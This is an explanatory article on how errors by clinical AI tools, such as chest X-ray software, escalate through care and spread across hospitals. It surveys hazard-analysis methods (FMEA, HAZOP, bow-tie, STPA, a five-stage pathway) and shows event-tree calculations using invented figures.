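# How a single AI error in healthcare escalates and spreads: methods, evidence and containment

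## What lies between a wrong AI output and a harmed patient

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns patterns from past medical data and applies them to new patients. It can look for tumours on scans, estimate sepsis risk, sort urgent cases from routine ones, or draft a doctor's notes. Some of its outputs are wrong. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Kale, Hogg and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI error as any inaccurate output, including those that can cause harm if nobody detects them in time.

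A wrong AI output harms a patient only if someone receives it, believes it, and acts, or fails to act, because of it. Those steps take time and often involve different people, so people usually have several chances to stop the error.

### What the tools put out, and who receives it

Tools that interpret images and signals label or outline a finding, such as a possible nodule on a chest X-ray or an irregular rhythm on a heart monitor. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* separates these tools from those whose main output is a risk score, alert, notification or prediction. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* also lists diagnostic suggestions, treatment recommendations and support for writing radiology reports.

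Who receives an AI output depends on its form. A radiologist (a doctor who specialises in reading images) sees the outline on the X-ray, a ward nurse gets the alert, and a family doctor signs the drafted note. When a triage tool moves a scan down the reading queue, the radiologist opens it later, and there may be no statement for anyone to agree or disagree with. Some programs work inside the scanner, reconstructing images or removing noise, and *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts these among the authorised uses of AI. Their output is the image itself, so anyone who has only that image has little to check it against.

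### A missed cancer

In a hospital where software screens each chest X-ray and a radiologist then writes the report, the software might mark a film as clear when it shows a small early lung cancer.

The radiologist has the first chance to catch the miss, by examining the film without relying on the mark. This is hard because a chest X-ray flattens the chest into two dimensions, so ribs and blood vessels can hide a tumour. HSSIB's *Missed detection of lung cancer on chest X-rays* (2021), a report by England's national patient-safety investigators, puts the share of lung cancers that readers miss on X-ray at about one in five. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* cites studies in which radiologists disagreed on only 1–3% of cases in an everyday mix. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts only people who have cancer, while an everyday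 mix includes many normal films that are easy to agree on. A second reader, who gives another chance to catch the miss, can be a colleague or, as in the double-reading study, an AI program that looks for what the first reader overlooked.

Suppose the radiologist agrees with the software, perhaps through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite having evidence that should have led one to reject it. The report reads "no suspicious lesion" and goes into the patient's record and to the general practitioner (GP) who asked for the X-ray. The GP typically relies on that sentence rather than looking at the image. But the patient is still coughing, and the mismatch between the symptom and the report is the next chance to catch the error. Bradley and colleagues, in a review that HSSIB cites, advised GPs to take only limited reassurance from a clear X-ray, and to consider further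 imaging or a referral for patients at high risk, or another X-ray if symptoms continue.

The miss begins to delay the patient's care at referral. In England, a suspicious chest X-ray should lead to a computed tomography (CT) scan within 72 hours, preferably on the same day, and then to a specialist clinic, according to *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. An X-ray read as clear triggers neither step, so there is no overdue scan or empty clinic slot for anyone to notice. The GP treats the cough as an infection, and when the antibiotics fail, somebody may or may not follow up on that further clue.

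HSSIB followed a real patient, Tracey, along nearly this path, except that people, not software, missed her cancer. She was 49 and had never smoked. A nurse practitioner gave her antibiotics for a presumed chest infection. A GP then sent her for an X-ray, but neither its report nor the report on a second X-ray mentioned possible cancer. She went back to the practice many times over the next seven months. Nine months after her first visit, a GP sent her to the emergency department with chest pain and ordered an urgent CT. The emergency department took a third X-ray, and its report also missed the cancer. The CT, a few days later, showed likely cancer that appeared to have spread throughout her lungs. The respiratory consultant told her that the earlier X-rays had shown signs suggesting cancer.

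Escalation means that an error's consequences grow more serious over the course of one patient's care, from output to decision to treatment to injury.

### A false alarm

The software can also make the opposite error, a false positive, and mark a nodule on a healthy person's X-ray where two shadows cross. The radiologist can dismiss it. If the radiologist keeps it in the report, a possible nodule enters the patient's record, the GP or the hospital refers the patient, and a CT follows within days. The CT is more accurate than the X-ray and will often rule out a nodule. A false negative differs mainly in that it removes the reason for doing this more accurate test.

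When the CT is also unclear, the error leads to repeat scans or a biopsy. In a biopsy, a doctor takes a sample of lung tissue, often with a needle, and may puncture the lung. The specialist who reviews the scans before the biopsy has one of the last chances to call it off. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, also list unnecessary treatment, anxiety and the use of scarce clinical capacity as possible consequences.

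*Impact of AI-assisted CXR analysis in detecting incidental lung nodules* reports on 512 patients in outpatient clinics outside respiratory medicine who had a CT after software gave their chest X-ray (CXR) an abnormal nodule score. The CT confirmed a nodule in 71.5% of them, so more than a quarter had a scan for a nodule that was not there. Thirty-six patients (7%) had lung cancer. Another 114 had active lung infections, so a scan could be useful even when the software was wrong about the nodule. These percentages do not measure the software's accuracy over all its flags, because only 31.7% of flagged patients had a CT, and their doctors presumably did not pick them at random.

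A needless scan also takes a slot from someone else. The United Kingdom has 8 CT scanners per million people, compared with a European average of 21.4, according to figures in HSSIB's report. A false alarm about one person can therefore delay the scan of another who does have cancer, even though no software made an error about that second person.

### Two ways for an error to spread

Propagation is the spread of an error, or of its consequences, to other records, patients, systems or institutions. In the case of the delayed scan, only the consequences spread. Errors themselves spread by two routes, which need different remedies.

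A transmitted error is a wrong output that people or systems pass on, for example in a record or a referral, and that the next user believes. Woolf, Kuzel and colleagues (2004), in *A String of Mistakes*, traced such an error in American family medicine, with no AI involved. While a practice was preparing a form letter to tell a patient the results of a lipid (blood fat) test, someone attached another patient's laboratory report. The doctor did not check whose results they were. The practice misjudged the patient's lipid status, misinformed the patient and delayed treatment. The report may have been accurate for the other patient, and its numbers would not have looked odd.

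Woolf and colleagues call an incident a cascade if one error causes another, and they found cascades in 58 of 75 incidents (77%). Eighteen doctors chose which incidents to report, so the figure is not a rate for primary care, and the researchers do not present it as one. They count an act as an error only if it was wrong in itself, whatever came before or after. If an AI wrongly reports an X-ray as clear, a GP who reasonably trusts the report has made no error under this rule, so the wrong output could escalate to an injury without counting as a cascade.

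In a shared-cause failure, the same fault produces errors at many sites because they use the same model, data or software. Suppose that twenty hospitals run the same X-ray software, and that it overlooks tumours behind the heart. All twenty are exposed to the same kind of miss, even though no record passes between them. Kale and colleagues distinguish an error, which can happen once, from a failure mode, a tendency to malfunction under certain conditions that makes errors recur. The fault can also arise after deployment through drift, a change in a model's performance as patients, equipment, coding or practice change. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a model in national use at the US Veterans Health Administration whose false positives increased over time.

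To remedy a transmitted error, someone has to follow the patient, find and correct each copy of the wrong statement, and tell the people who acted on it. A check at the point of receipt, such as matching the name on a laboratory report, can stop the next such error. These steps do not fix a shared cause, because correcting one patient's record leaves the software unchanged at that hospital and the other nineteen. Whoever controls the model has to repair, restrict or withdraw it everywhere, and then somebody has to search for the earlier patients whom the fault affected. Detecting a shared cause also requires comparing many cases, since a single missed tumour looks like bad luck. The two routes can combine, because withdrawing a faulty model does not delete what it has already added to patients' records.

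### Barriers and the holes in them

Safety researchers had terms for describing such chains before clinical AI was widely used. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as X-ray software with a blind spot. A barrier is any step that can stop an error before it reaches the patient, such as a second reader, a confirmatory test or a software check. A near miss is an error that could have had consequences but did not, often because a barrier worked. Near misses are useful evidence but can easily go unrecorded. In *Ethical, Medicolegal, and Organisational Pressures Shape Patient Safety at Hospital Interfaces*, a study of Romanian hospitals, staff described how laboratory workers noticed that a specimen label did not match the register and withdrew the samples before analysis. This error, like the others that staff stopped, was never recorded in the incident system.

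*Human error* (Reason, 2000) describes defences as slices of Swiss cheese, one behind another, each with holes that open, shut and move. Most of the field uses this model. An accident usually happens only when holes in many slices line up for a moment. The holes come from active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and violations of people in direct contact with the patient, and their effect is usually short-lived. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, builders, managers and writers of procedures, and can lie dormant for years before they combine with an active failure. An AI model with a blind spot fits this description well, as does a hospital's decision to show radiologists the software's mark before they have looked at the film. Reason argued that people can find and fix latent conditions before anything goes wrong, whereas the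 exact form of an active failure is hard to foresee.

The Swiss cheese diagram is less clear than its popularity suggests. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, surveyed 85 people who said they knew the model well, most of whom had worked in healthcare quality management. Fewer than half read the arrow as the path from hazard to patient harm, and only 31% counted an active error as a hole. The respondents were volunteers and Perneger wrote the answer key himself, so some of the disagreement may be with his interpretation. The results are still a reason to define terms before using them.

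A second difficulty, which bears more directly on AI, is that checks may depend on each other. Each extra slice helps a good deal if the holes move at random. But dependent checks tend to fail on the same cases, because they use the same information or because one influences the other, so their holes line up far more often than they would by chance. A radiologist who reads the film after seeing the software's "clear" may be a dependent check.

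*Toxic Cascades* (Dovey, Green and colleagues, 2001) sorts medical errors by how much harm they do and names the categories after running water. Trickles, such as misfiled records, irritate staff but do no direct harm. Creeks could do serious harm, such as prescribing a drug to a patient who is allergic to it. Rivers, such as an undiagnosed fracture, do harm patients, and torrents kill them. Staff tend to fix the immediate problem when they find a trickle or creek, and seldom look for its source. They often blame an individual for a river, and the next person in the same job could make the same error.

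The model already allowed for cascades that cross organisational boundaries, and for mistakes discovered long after they were made and far from where they began. Both features apply to an AI output that travels in a referral letter. A companion piece, *The Patient Safety Grid* (2001), placed errors at the interfaces between care settings as well as inside them. It conjectured that most errors are trickles, but acknowledged on the same page that nobody knew how often the two lower levels of error occur or what happens after them.

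### Two opposite mistakes

Sebin and Karaman Sebin, who trace AI risk through a five-stage pathway from an upstream flaw to harm, warn against treating every technical failure as an injury. They cite a review of 1,469 patient encounters in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics that used a large language model (software that generates text) to advise clinicians. Reviewers judged the model's recommendations actively harmful in 115 encounters. Of those recommendations, 67 appeared in the final notes and 48 did not. The figure of 67 is a count of entries in notes, not of injured patients.

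The other mistake is to treat every correct output as safe. A tool that finds more true cases can still do harm if referrals outnumber the specialist appointments available, or if nobody acts on the finding. HSIB's *Failures in communication or follow-up of unexpected significant radiological findings* (2019), by the same English investigators under their earlier name, describes a woman of 76 who went to an emergency department with chest pain. Doctors diagnosed and treated a heart attack, and she went home. Twelve days after her chest X-ray, a radiology report correctly identified a possible lung cancer. The hospital sent a letter and an email to her cardiac team and a copy of the letter to her GP. Neither letter arrived, and nobody acted on the email, which did. Three months later she saw her GP with weight loss and a cough, and the GP found the report among her old results. She died just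 over two months after the hospital confirmed the cancer. HSIB identified read receipts as one of the weak points in such systems, since they record that someone opened a report but not whether anyone acted on it.

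## Hazard analysis: tracing the paths of an error before deployment

A hospital about to install an AI tool has no accidents with that tool to learn from. Incident reviews help later patients, but to protect the first ones, someone has to work out in advance how a wrong output could reach them. Engineers call this prospective hazard analysis. Other industries developed most of its methods long before clinical AI existed.

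Suppose the hospital in the earlier example has not yet installed its chest X-ray software. The software will mark each X-ray "abnormal" or "clear" and move those marked "abnormal" to the front of the reading queue. A radiologist will then report on each X-ray, and a GP will act on the report. The methods below all start from a description like this one, but they lead a team to notice different things.

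### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a bottom-up method. A team maps the process, lists every way each step could fail, and records the causes of each failure mode and its effect on the patient. The map needs to be complete because the team will miss the failure modes of any step left out of it.

Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024), in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, apply to AI a version of FMEA that the American Association of Physicists in Medicine published for radiotherapy. They chose radiotherapy as a model because its clinics already run very complex machines, any part of which may fail, with a high level of patient safety. In the first round the team ignores the checks that the clinic already has, so that trust in them does not colour the analysis. It then gives each failure mode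 three scores from 1 to 10:

- Occurrence (O) runs from 1, for a failure in fewer than 0.01% of cases, to 10, for one in more than 5%.
- Severity (S) runs from 1, for no effect, to 10, for a catastrophe.
- Lack of detectability (D) runs from 1, for a failure that staff would almost certainly notice, to 10, for one that is the most likely to slip past them.

The product of the three is the risk priority number, RPN = O × S × D. Mercolli and colleagues worked through an example in which an AI system looks for tumours on a PET/CT scan (a CT combined with a scan of a radioactive tracer) and doctors then decide on treatment. These are some of their scores:

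| What fails | Cause | O | S | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives a wrong output | Non-robust model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| AI gives a wrong output | Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| AI gives a wrong output | Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Data do not reach the AI intact | Network failure | 4 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Doctors misinterpret the data | Faulty AI output | 6 | 10 | 2 | 120 |
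| Doctors misinterpret the data | Human error | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 |
| Doctors choose the wrong treatment | Insufficient decision support | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 |

A non-robust model can give wrong results when its input is faulty or slightly altered. Mercolli and colleagues give this hazard only 3 for occurrence because they assume that nobody is attacking the system and that the scans are roughly the kind the model was designed for. They give it 8 for severity because a missed tumour could lead to the wrong treatment, and 10 for detectability because the miss might go unnoticed. They set these scores without knowing anything about the particular model, reasoning that a clinic in that position has to assume the worst. The total of 240 therefore partly reflects missing information, and a clinic that could see the vendor's own risk analysis, or test the model itself, might score the hazard lower.

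For the chest X-ray software, "marks a film with a tumour as clear" would probably rank near the top for the same reasons. The hospital would focus on that failure, for example by giving radiologists more reading time or asking a second radiologist to sign off. Afterwards the team scores the failure again. If a second reader brought detectability down from 10 to 4, the number would fall from 240 to 96.

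The scores are ranks, so multiplying them can put failures in a strange order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. The occurrence score rises tenfold from the bottom of its scale to the top, while the frequency it represents rises at least five-hundredfold. As a result, a rare, undetectable catastrophe scores 1 × 10 × 10 = 100, while a frequent nuisance that staff usually notice can score 10 × 4 × 3 = 120. Mercolli and colleagues themselves ask whether the multiplication is meaningful. They add that the scores are subjective, since reliable data are often missing, and that the result can vary widely.

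They do not answer the objection directly, but their use of the numbers suggests a reply. A team needs the product only to decide where to add checks first and to see whether a change has helped. The product does not have to be a measurement for these purposes, provided that reasonable disagreement about the scores would not change the ranking. In their own table it may, because a team that gave the non-robust model a 5 for detectability would get a product of 120, the same as three other rows. A sensible precaution is to look at every failure with a high severity score, whatever its product.

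FMEA also considers failures one at a time, so combinations are easy to overlook. Mercolli and colleagues therefore add a fault tree, which starts from the harm and works backwards to its causes. (An event tree works forwards from a fault to its possible outcomes.) Branches of a fault tree meet at gates. At an "or" gate, a single cause is enough. For example, either a blurred film or a flaw in the model can produce a wrong mark. At an "and" gate, several things have to go wrong together. For example, the report gives a false "clear" only if both the software and the radiologist miss the tumour.

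Mercolli and colleagues regard "and" gates as a safety feature. They suggest that a clinic could, in principle, accept an unreliable AI system and concentrate all its checks on the doctors' decision, so that every wrong output is recognised there. That seems too hopeful for the chest X-ray case, where the software and a radiologist who has seen its mark may not be independent checks, and the tree doesn't show whether they are.

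### HAZOP guide words

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry, where engineers used it to ask what would happen if the flow in a pipe stopped, reversed or carried the wrong substance. The team picks one flow, states what it should do, and applies a fixed list of guide words to it. In the X-ray department, the flow might be the software's mark, which should reach the radiologist with the right film.

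| Guide word | Deviation | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | The film arrives without a mark | The radiologist takes the missing mark to mean "clear" |
| More | The software marks too many films as abnormal | Urgent films wait behind false alarms |
| Part of | The software has examined only one of two views | The mark covers less than the radiologist thinks |
| Reverse | An abnormal film carries a "clear" mark | The radiologist feels reassured and looks less closely |
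| Other than | The mark belongs to another patient's film | Two patients may get wrong reports |
| Late | The mark arrives after the radiologist has signed the report | Nobody reopens the report |

The missing mark shows what the guide words add. In the FMEA table above, a network failure scores 1 for detectability, on the assumption that somebody will notice it. The guide word "no" prompts the team to ask how a radiologist would interpret a film with no mark on it, which may depend on whether the screen shows an error message or an empty space.

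Guide words are less useful for explaining why a person would accept a wrong mark. Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, rate HAZOP as only moderately explicit about how people and AI interact, because it does not model feedback or how far clinicians come to trust a tool. They are arguing for a rival method, so they are not neutral, but the table supports their rating because it lists what could happen to the mark and has little about the person reading it.

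### The bow-tie diagram

A bow-tie diagram has a single event at its centre, the point at which people lose control of a hazard. The threats that could cause the event are on the left, and its consequences are on the right. The team draws barriers on the lines in between, where those on the left prevent the event and those on the right limit its consequences.

For the X-ray software, the event might be a radiologist signing a report that wrongly calls a film clear. The threats include a tumour the software misses, a blurred film and a hurried radiologist. Possible barriers are a local test of the software, a rule that staff retake blurred films, and a second reader. One consequence on the right is a late diagnosis, which a GP can still prevent by investigating a persistent cough despite the clear report. Another is that doctors at a second hospital receive the report and believe it. If the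 first hospital keeps no list of who received the report, the diagram clearly shows that this line has no barrier.

The diagram makes barriers look more independent than they are. A shortage of radiologists could both rush the first reader and remove the second, although the two appear in different places on the diagram. Each diagram also covers only one central event, so the hospital would need another for a false alarm, which has different consequences and mostly different barriers.

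### System-theoretic process analysis

The methods so far mostly look for steps that can go wrong. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is based on the idea that accidents also happen when every part works as designed but the parts control one another badly. Analysts treat people, departments and software as controllers, which give instructions and receive feedback. For the X-ray software, the analysis would run as follows.

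1. The team names the losses, the outcomes that it must prevent. A patient with cancer may get treatment too late, or a healthy one may suffer an injury from a needless biopsy.
2. It names the hazards, the states of the system that can lead to a loss. One is that a film showing cancer leaves the reading room with no follow-up arranged.
3. It draws the control structure. A manager sets the software's threshold, the software orders the queue, the radiologist signs the report and the GP refers the patient. Other arrows show the feedback to each of them.
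4. It looks for unsafe control actions by asking four questions about every instruction: what happens if nobody gives it, if somebody gives it wrongly, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and if it stops too soon or goes on too long? A radiologist might sign the report before examining the film. A GP might stop following up a cough too soon.
5. It writes causal scenarios that explain each unsafe action. The radiologist might sign early because the mark appears on the screen before the film does, because forty films are waiting, or because the software has seemed right all week.

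Drawing the feedback reveals a weakness that is easy to miss with the other methods. Patients with a reported nodule get a CT, but those with a clear report usually don't, so the radiologist can learn of the software's false alarms within days but of its misses only months later, if at all. This gap in feedback could lead a careful radiologist to trust the software too much, but FMEA has no obvious row for recording it because no step in the process has failed.

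Hagiwara and colleagues used STPA to study clinicians working with computer-aided diagnosis, meaning AI that suggests whether a case is healthy or diseased. They started from four losses: harm to the patient, delayed or incorrect treatment decisions, unreliable diagnoses, and clinicians' loss of trust in the system. Their five hazards are over-reliance on the system, rejecting its advice too readily, unclear explanations, poor communication, and a mismatch between the output and the clinician's understanding of it. They derived 12 unsafe control actions and 22 causal scenarios from five control actions. In one scenario, the clinician misreads an explanation from the system that is technically correct but does not fit how the clinician thinks about the case.

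They turned the results into six design guidelines. A system should give clear explanations, show its status and confidence, let clinicians ask for more detail, prompt them to reflect before accepting a diagnosis, point out where its explanations conflict, and avoid overloading them. The analysis leaves out faults in the data, the algorithm and the imaging equipment. If the chest X-ray software missed tumours behind the heart, this STPA would cover how a radiologist responds to the false "clear" but not the fault that caused it.

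One of the guidelines comes with a weak test. Hagiwara and colleagues used 40 images to compare methods for explaining why a model had classified a skin mole as it did. Two of the methods highlight the parts of the image that influenced the model, and the highlighted regions overlapped by only 0.13 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. They propose treating agreement of 0.4 or less as low and warning the clinician, but with an average of 0.13, most images would trigger the warning. In their worked example, a score of 0.363 prompts the clinician to look again, although that is well above the average. No clinicians took part in the study. They also acknowledge that explanations can agree while reflecting the same mistake by the model.

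Radiotherapy has more experience with STPA. Foote, McClatchy and colleagues (2025), in *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, analysed a treatment in which staff draw up a new radiation plan during the session from a scan taken that day. Their hospital's treatment system and patient-record software came from different companies. The team found 119 control actions and 496 ways they could be unsafe. Existing checks would catch 257 of these, and the team looked for new safeguards against the other 239. The most frequent causes were distraction or accidental omission (20.1% of the causes listed), rushing (17.2%) and poor training (15.9%).

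Most of the unsafe actions came from interactions between people and software, and relatively few from software failures. For instance, information about how to position the patient might not get from one company's system to the other's because a therapist forgot to enter it or did not know where to enter it. Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, give similar examples from a machine that follows a tumour as the patient moves. A therapist might not enter the patient's own tracking settings because the default settings seem suitable, because somebody recorded the right ones in the wrong place, or because the settings went back to the default before treatment. Chest X-ray software could have the same problem if an update reset the threshold that the hospital had chosen.

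An FMEA team looking for broken steps could easily miss such cases, and Hindmarsh and colleagues chose STPA because they consider FMEA's model of accidents too simple for complex systems. The evidence that STPA finds more problems is weaker than the argument for it. Foote and colleagues did not compare their STPA with an FMEA of the same set-up. They cite Wegener and colleagues, whose FMEA of the same treatment system identified human lapses, such as failing to review every detail of a plan. After a year of treatments, Wegener and colleagues checked their analysis against the safety events that staff had reported. Some of their concerns had turned out not to apply, and several failures they had not foreseen had occurred. FMEA therefore leaves gaps, but nobody knows whether STPA would have identified the failures that Wegener and colleagues missed.

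### The five-stage pathway and its gates

The methods above come from engineering and suit almost any system, but Sebin and Karaman Sebin designed their five-stage pathway for healthcare AI. The first stage is an upstream vulnerability, such as unreliable labels on the films used to train the AI. The second is the AI's behaviour, such as marking a film that shows a tumour as clear. In the third, human-workflow mediation, the radiologist accepts, questions or ignores the mark. The fourth is the decision or system effect, in this case a CT that nobody orders, and the fifth is harm. Real events may skip stages, branch or repeat, and people can interrupt them at any point.

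Each stage has a gate, where a specific person has to check something. For every stage, Sebin and Karaman Sebin list indicators to monitor, the people responsible, a response, and an "escalation criterion", meaning a finding serious enough to call for stronger action.

| Stage | Gate | Indicators | Escalation criterion | Example response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream vulnerability | Validate the target, data and measurements | Missing data, disagreement over labels, under-represented groups | An unexplained shift in the data, or a group with too few cases | Hold deployment, revise, validate again |
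| AI behaviour | Show that the model works locally, and define when it should give no answer | Local performance, errors by patient group, unfamiliar inputs | Performance outside local limits, or worse after a new version | Restrict use, return to the old version or suspend |
| Human-workflow mediation | Test how staff rely on the tool, and settle who checks what | Agreement with wrong advice, overrides, time spent checking | Unsafe reliance, or outputs that nobody deals with | Redesign the work, clarify roles, retest |
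| Decision or system effect | Check that services can absorb the results | Tests, referrals, waiting times, workload | More demand than capacity, or meaningful delays | Change the threshold, add capacity, narrow the use |
| Harm | Report incidents in a form that others can learn from | Harms and near misses per use, severity, recurrence | A serious or repeated event | Contain, report, correct or withdraw |

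The fourth gate covers the harm that correct outputs can cause by overloading a service, a harm that a team could miss with any of the other methods. For the X-ray tool, the hospital can estimate the extra demand for CT scans before launch.

Some of the other indicators in the table are harder to obtain than they look. To measure how often radiologists agree with wrong advice, a hospital has to know which advice was wrong. For films marked clear, that means following patients for months or adding test films with known answers to the queue. Unlike the other gates, the last one cannot help the patient involved, because it relies on reports of harm that has already happened.

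Sebin and Karaman Sebin state that nobody has prospectively validated the template. They give no numerical limits, so each hospital has to set its own in advance, based on its staffing, the tool's purpose and what would happen without the tool. They chose the studies behind the pathway to illustrate it and did not search the literature systematically. They present the gates as safeguards for others to test, and say there is limited evidence so far that this kind of governance reduces harm to patients.

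### Beyond the hospital

A hospital's hazard analysis normally stops at the hospital's own boundaries. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to trace risks beyond them, into wider society. Probabilistic risk assessment is a method from nuclear power and aerospace for estimating how likely each sequence of failures is and how much damage it would do. They adapt it for general-purpose AI, not medical devices in particular, and favour breadth over detail.

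They trace a path from some feature of an AI system, through intermediate steps, to a harm. They place "propagation operators" between the steps, which they define as descriptive mechanisms for how risks pass into societal systems and accumulate, change and grow on the way. The operators are 26 labels in seven groups, not equations, and an assessor uses them to ask where a risk might go next.

In their first example, an AI system makes diagnoses that are biased against some group of patients ("skew"). The small harms add up as more people use the system ("accrual"). Other healthcare providers adopt similar models, so the same group does badly across many of them ("correlation"). Medical practice then adapts to relying on these systems ("entrainment"), and the path ends in an effect on public health among vulnerable groups.

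The second example is AI that writes code. Developers misuse it through carelessness, and self-copying scripts begin to exploit further weaknesses. The same security problems then appear across critical infrastructure. Outsiders such as the police cannot see how people are using the system, and coordinated attacks eventually cause economic damage.

The labels are not always consistent. In the medical example, "accrual" means that small harms add up, but the full list calls this "accumulation" and defines "accrual" as the growing chance, over time, of a rare, serious event. Two assessors could easily label the same path differently.

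For chest X-ray software, correlation is close to a shared-cause failure. Entrainment could also make a faulty version harder to withdraw, which is easy to overlook in a single hospital. If departments come to depend on the software and train fewer people to read films without it, fewer staff can take over the work when it is withdrawn.

Wisakanto and colleagues let assessors analyse each operator with data and models, with structured expert judgement, or in words alone. They expect expert judgement to be usual for steps that pass through society. When they described their assessment tool, a spreadsheet, it was an early (alpha) version in its first user tests.

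### Possible paths and unknown frequencies

Any of these methods can reveal a path to harm that nobody had thought of. That is often reason enough to act, since a clear error message for films without a mark costs little, and a hospital need not wait for a patient to be harmed before adding one. The methods offer at best a judgement of how many patients would be harmed in this way.

Hindmarsh and colleagues point out that STPA takes no account of how likely or how severe a scenario is. Their analysis produced 595 causal scenarios, too many to examine in detail, so they asked the clinical team how interesting each one was and followed up 61. The team's interest depended on whether existing checks already covered a scenario, whether it was new, and whether it would be hard to prevent. This was a practical way to choose, but it reflects one department's recent experience, and they warn against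 applying the results elsewhere. They estimate that an experienced team would need 200 to 250 working hours for an equally thorough analysis.

The number of unsafe actions does not measure danger either. Foote and colleagues found 496 after dividing the work into 119 control actions, while Hindmarsh and colleagues found 108 after dividing it into 21. Both found roughly four or five unsafe versions of each action, about what one would expect from asking the same four questions every time. A team that modelled the chest X-ray department in finer detail would get a longer list, even though the department would be no less safe.

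Methods that do include likelihood usually rely on experts to estimate it. The occurrence scores in FMEA correspond to actual percentages, but clinics rarely have enough data on a new AI tool to choose between them. Wisakanto and colleagues use broad probability bands to avoid false precision. When assessors disagree, they compare their reasons and choose the highest reasonable estimate to avoid underestimating the risk. This rule is sound for deciding what to guard against, but it makes the estimates poor forecasts.

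It is also hard to tell whether safeguards based on a hazard analysis work. Foote and colleagues introduced several, including special training and a team meeting before each treatment. Because they made these changes during the first year of treatments, they could not measure the effect on error rates.

To estimate how often an error would follow a given path, the hospital with the X-ray software would need at least three figures: how often the software marks a cancer as clear, how often radiologists catch those cancers on the same films, and how often a GP pursues the symptoms after a clear report.

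## Calculation and simulation: how an error grows through checks and systems

With those figures, the hospital could fill in an event tree for a cancer that the software marks as clear. The tree splits in two at every check. On one branch somebody catches the error, and on the other it goes on to the next check. The chance that the software misses an abnormal case and the miss gets past every check is

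P = p × (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × …

where p is the chance that the software misses the case. The first catch rate, c₁, is the share of those misses that the first check catches. The second, c₂, is the share that the second check catches among the cases that the first check has already let through, and so on down the chain. It is tempting to put in how well each check performs on its own, but this can make the result far too low.

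### A worked example

This example uses invented figures. Fifty hospitals run the same chest X-ray software. Each sees 1,000 abnormal cases a month, and the software misses 20 of them. Radiologists catch 60% of the misses, which leaves 8. A second check that is independent of the first catches half of those and leaves 4. If the second check relies on the first report, as when a GP reads the conclusion without looking at the film, it catches only 10% and leaves 7.2.

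Suppose nobody discovers the fault for six months. Fifty hospitals over six months make 300 hospital-months, so the error reaches 1,200 patients with the independent check and 2,160 with the dependent one, even though the software and the radiologists are equally good in both cases.

Not all of these patients are harmed. To count injuries, the hospital would have to add more branches, and it would probably have less data for each.

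The formula multiplies its inputs, so halving any one of them halves the result, but some inputs could plausibly vary more than others. The table starts from the 2,160 patients and changes one input at a time, over ranges that are also invented.

| Input | Value in the example | Better case | Worse case | Worse ÷ better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases the software misses | 2% | 1%: 1,080 patients | 4%: 4,320 patients | 4 |
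| Misses the radiologist catches | 60% | 80%: 1,080 patients | 40%: 3,240 patients | 3 |
| Remaining misses the second check catches | 10% | 50%: 1,200 patients | 0%: 2,400 patients | 2 |
| Time before discovery | 6 months | 1 month: 360 patients | 24 months: 8,640 patients | 24 |

The time before discovery matters most here because it has the widest range: a fault that nobody is looking for can last for years, while a catch rate cannot fall below zero. The formula ignores the effect of catch rates on this time. A radiologist who keeps finding tumours in the same place on films the software marked "clear" may start to suspect the software. If the checks fail on the same cases as the software, nobody sees the pattern. A dependent check can therefore let more errors through each month and also delay discovery.

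Catch rates are also easy to misread, so the share of errors that escape is the better number to watch. Raising a catch rate from 60% to 70% cuts the errors that get through by a quarter, while a smaller rise, from 90% to 95%, cuts them by half.

### Why a second check catches less than the first

Even two readers who never communicate can be dependent checks, because some cases are difficult for everyone.

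Suppose 12 of the 20 missed tumours are faint but visible, and the other 8 are hidden behind the heart. A radiologist catches 90% of the faint ones and 15% of the hidden ones, which comes to 12 of the 20, or 60% as before. A second, equally skilled radiologist then reads the same films without seeing the first report.

| Type of tumour | Missed by the software | Left after the first radiologist | Left after the second radiologist |
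|---|---|---|---|
| Faint but visible | 12 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Hidden behind the heart | 8 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Total | 20 | 8 | 5.9 |

Either radiologist reading alone would catch 60% of the 20 tumours, but the second catches only 26% of the 8 that the first misses, because the first has already found most of the easy cases. This leaves 5.9 tumours undetected, while a manager who applied the 60% figure twice would expect 3.2. The independent check in the worked example would therefore have to use different information, such as a CT scan or a persistent cough, and not just a second reading of the same film.

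*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) measured falling catch rates in a chain of language models doing financial analysis, with no people involved. Each model worked on the previous one's output. The chance that a false figure escaped detection rose from 24.6% at the first hand-over to 89.3% at the last. Adding a check only at the end of the chain reduced the share of surviving false figures from 60.7% to 58.4%. The paper's explanation is that the models turn a number that can be looked up into a confident narrative that is much harder to check. In a hospital, "9 mm nodule" could become "small nodule" in a summary and "nothing of concern" in a letter. The paper claims that chains of medical summaries have the same flaw, but its tests used financial material.

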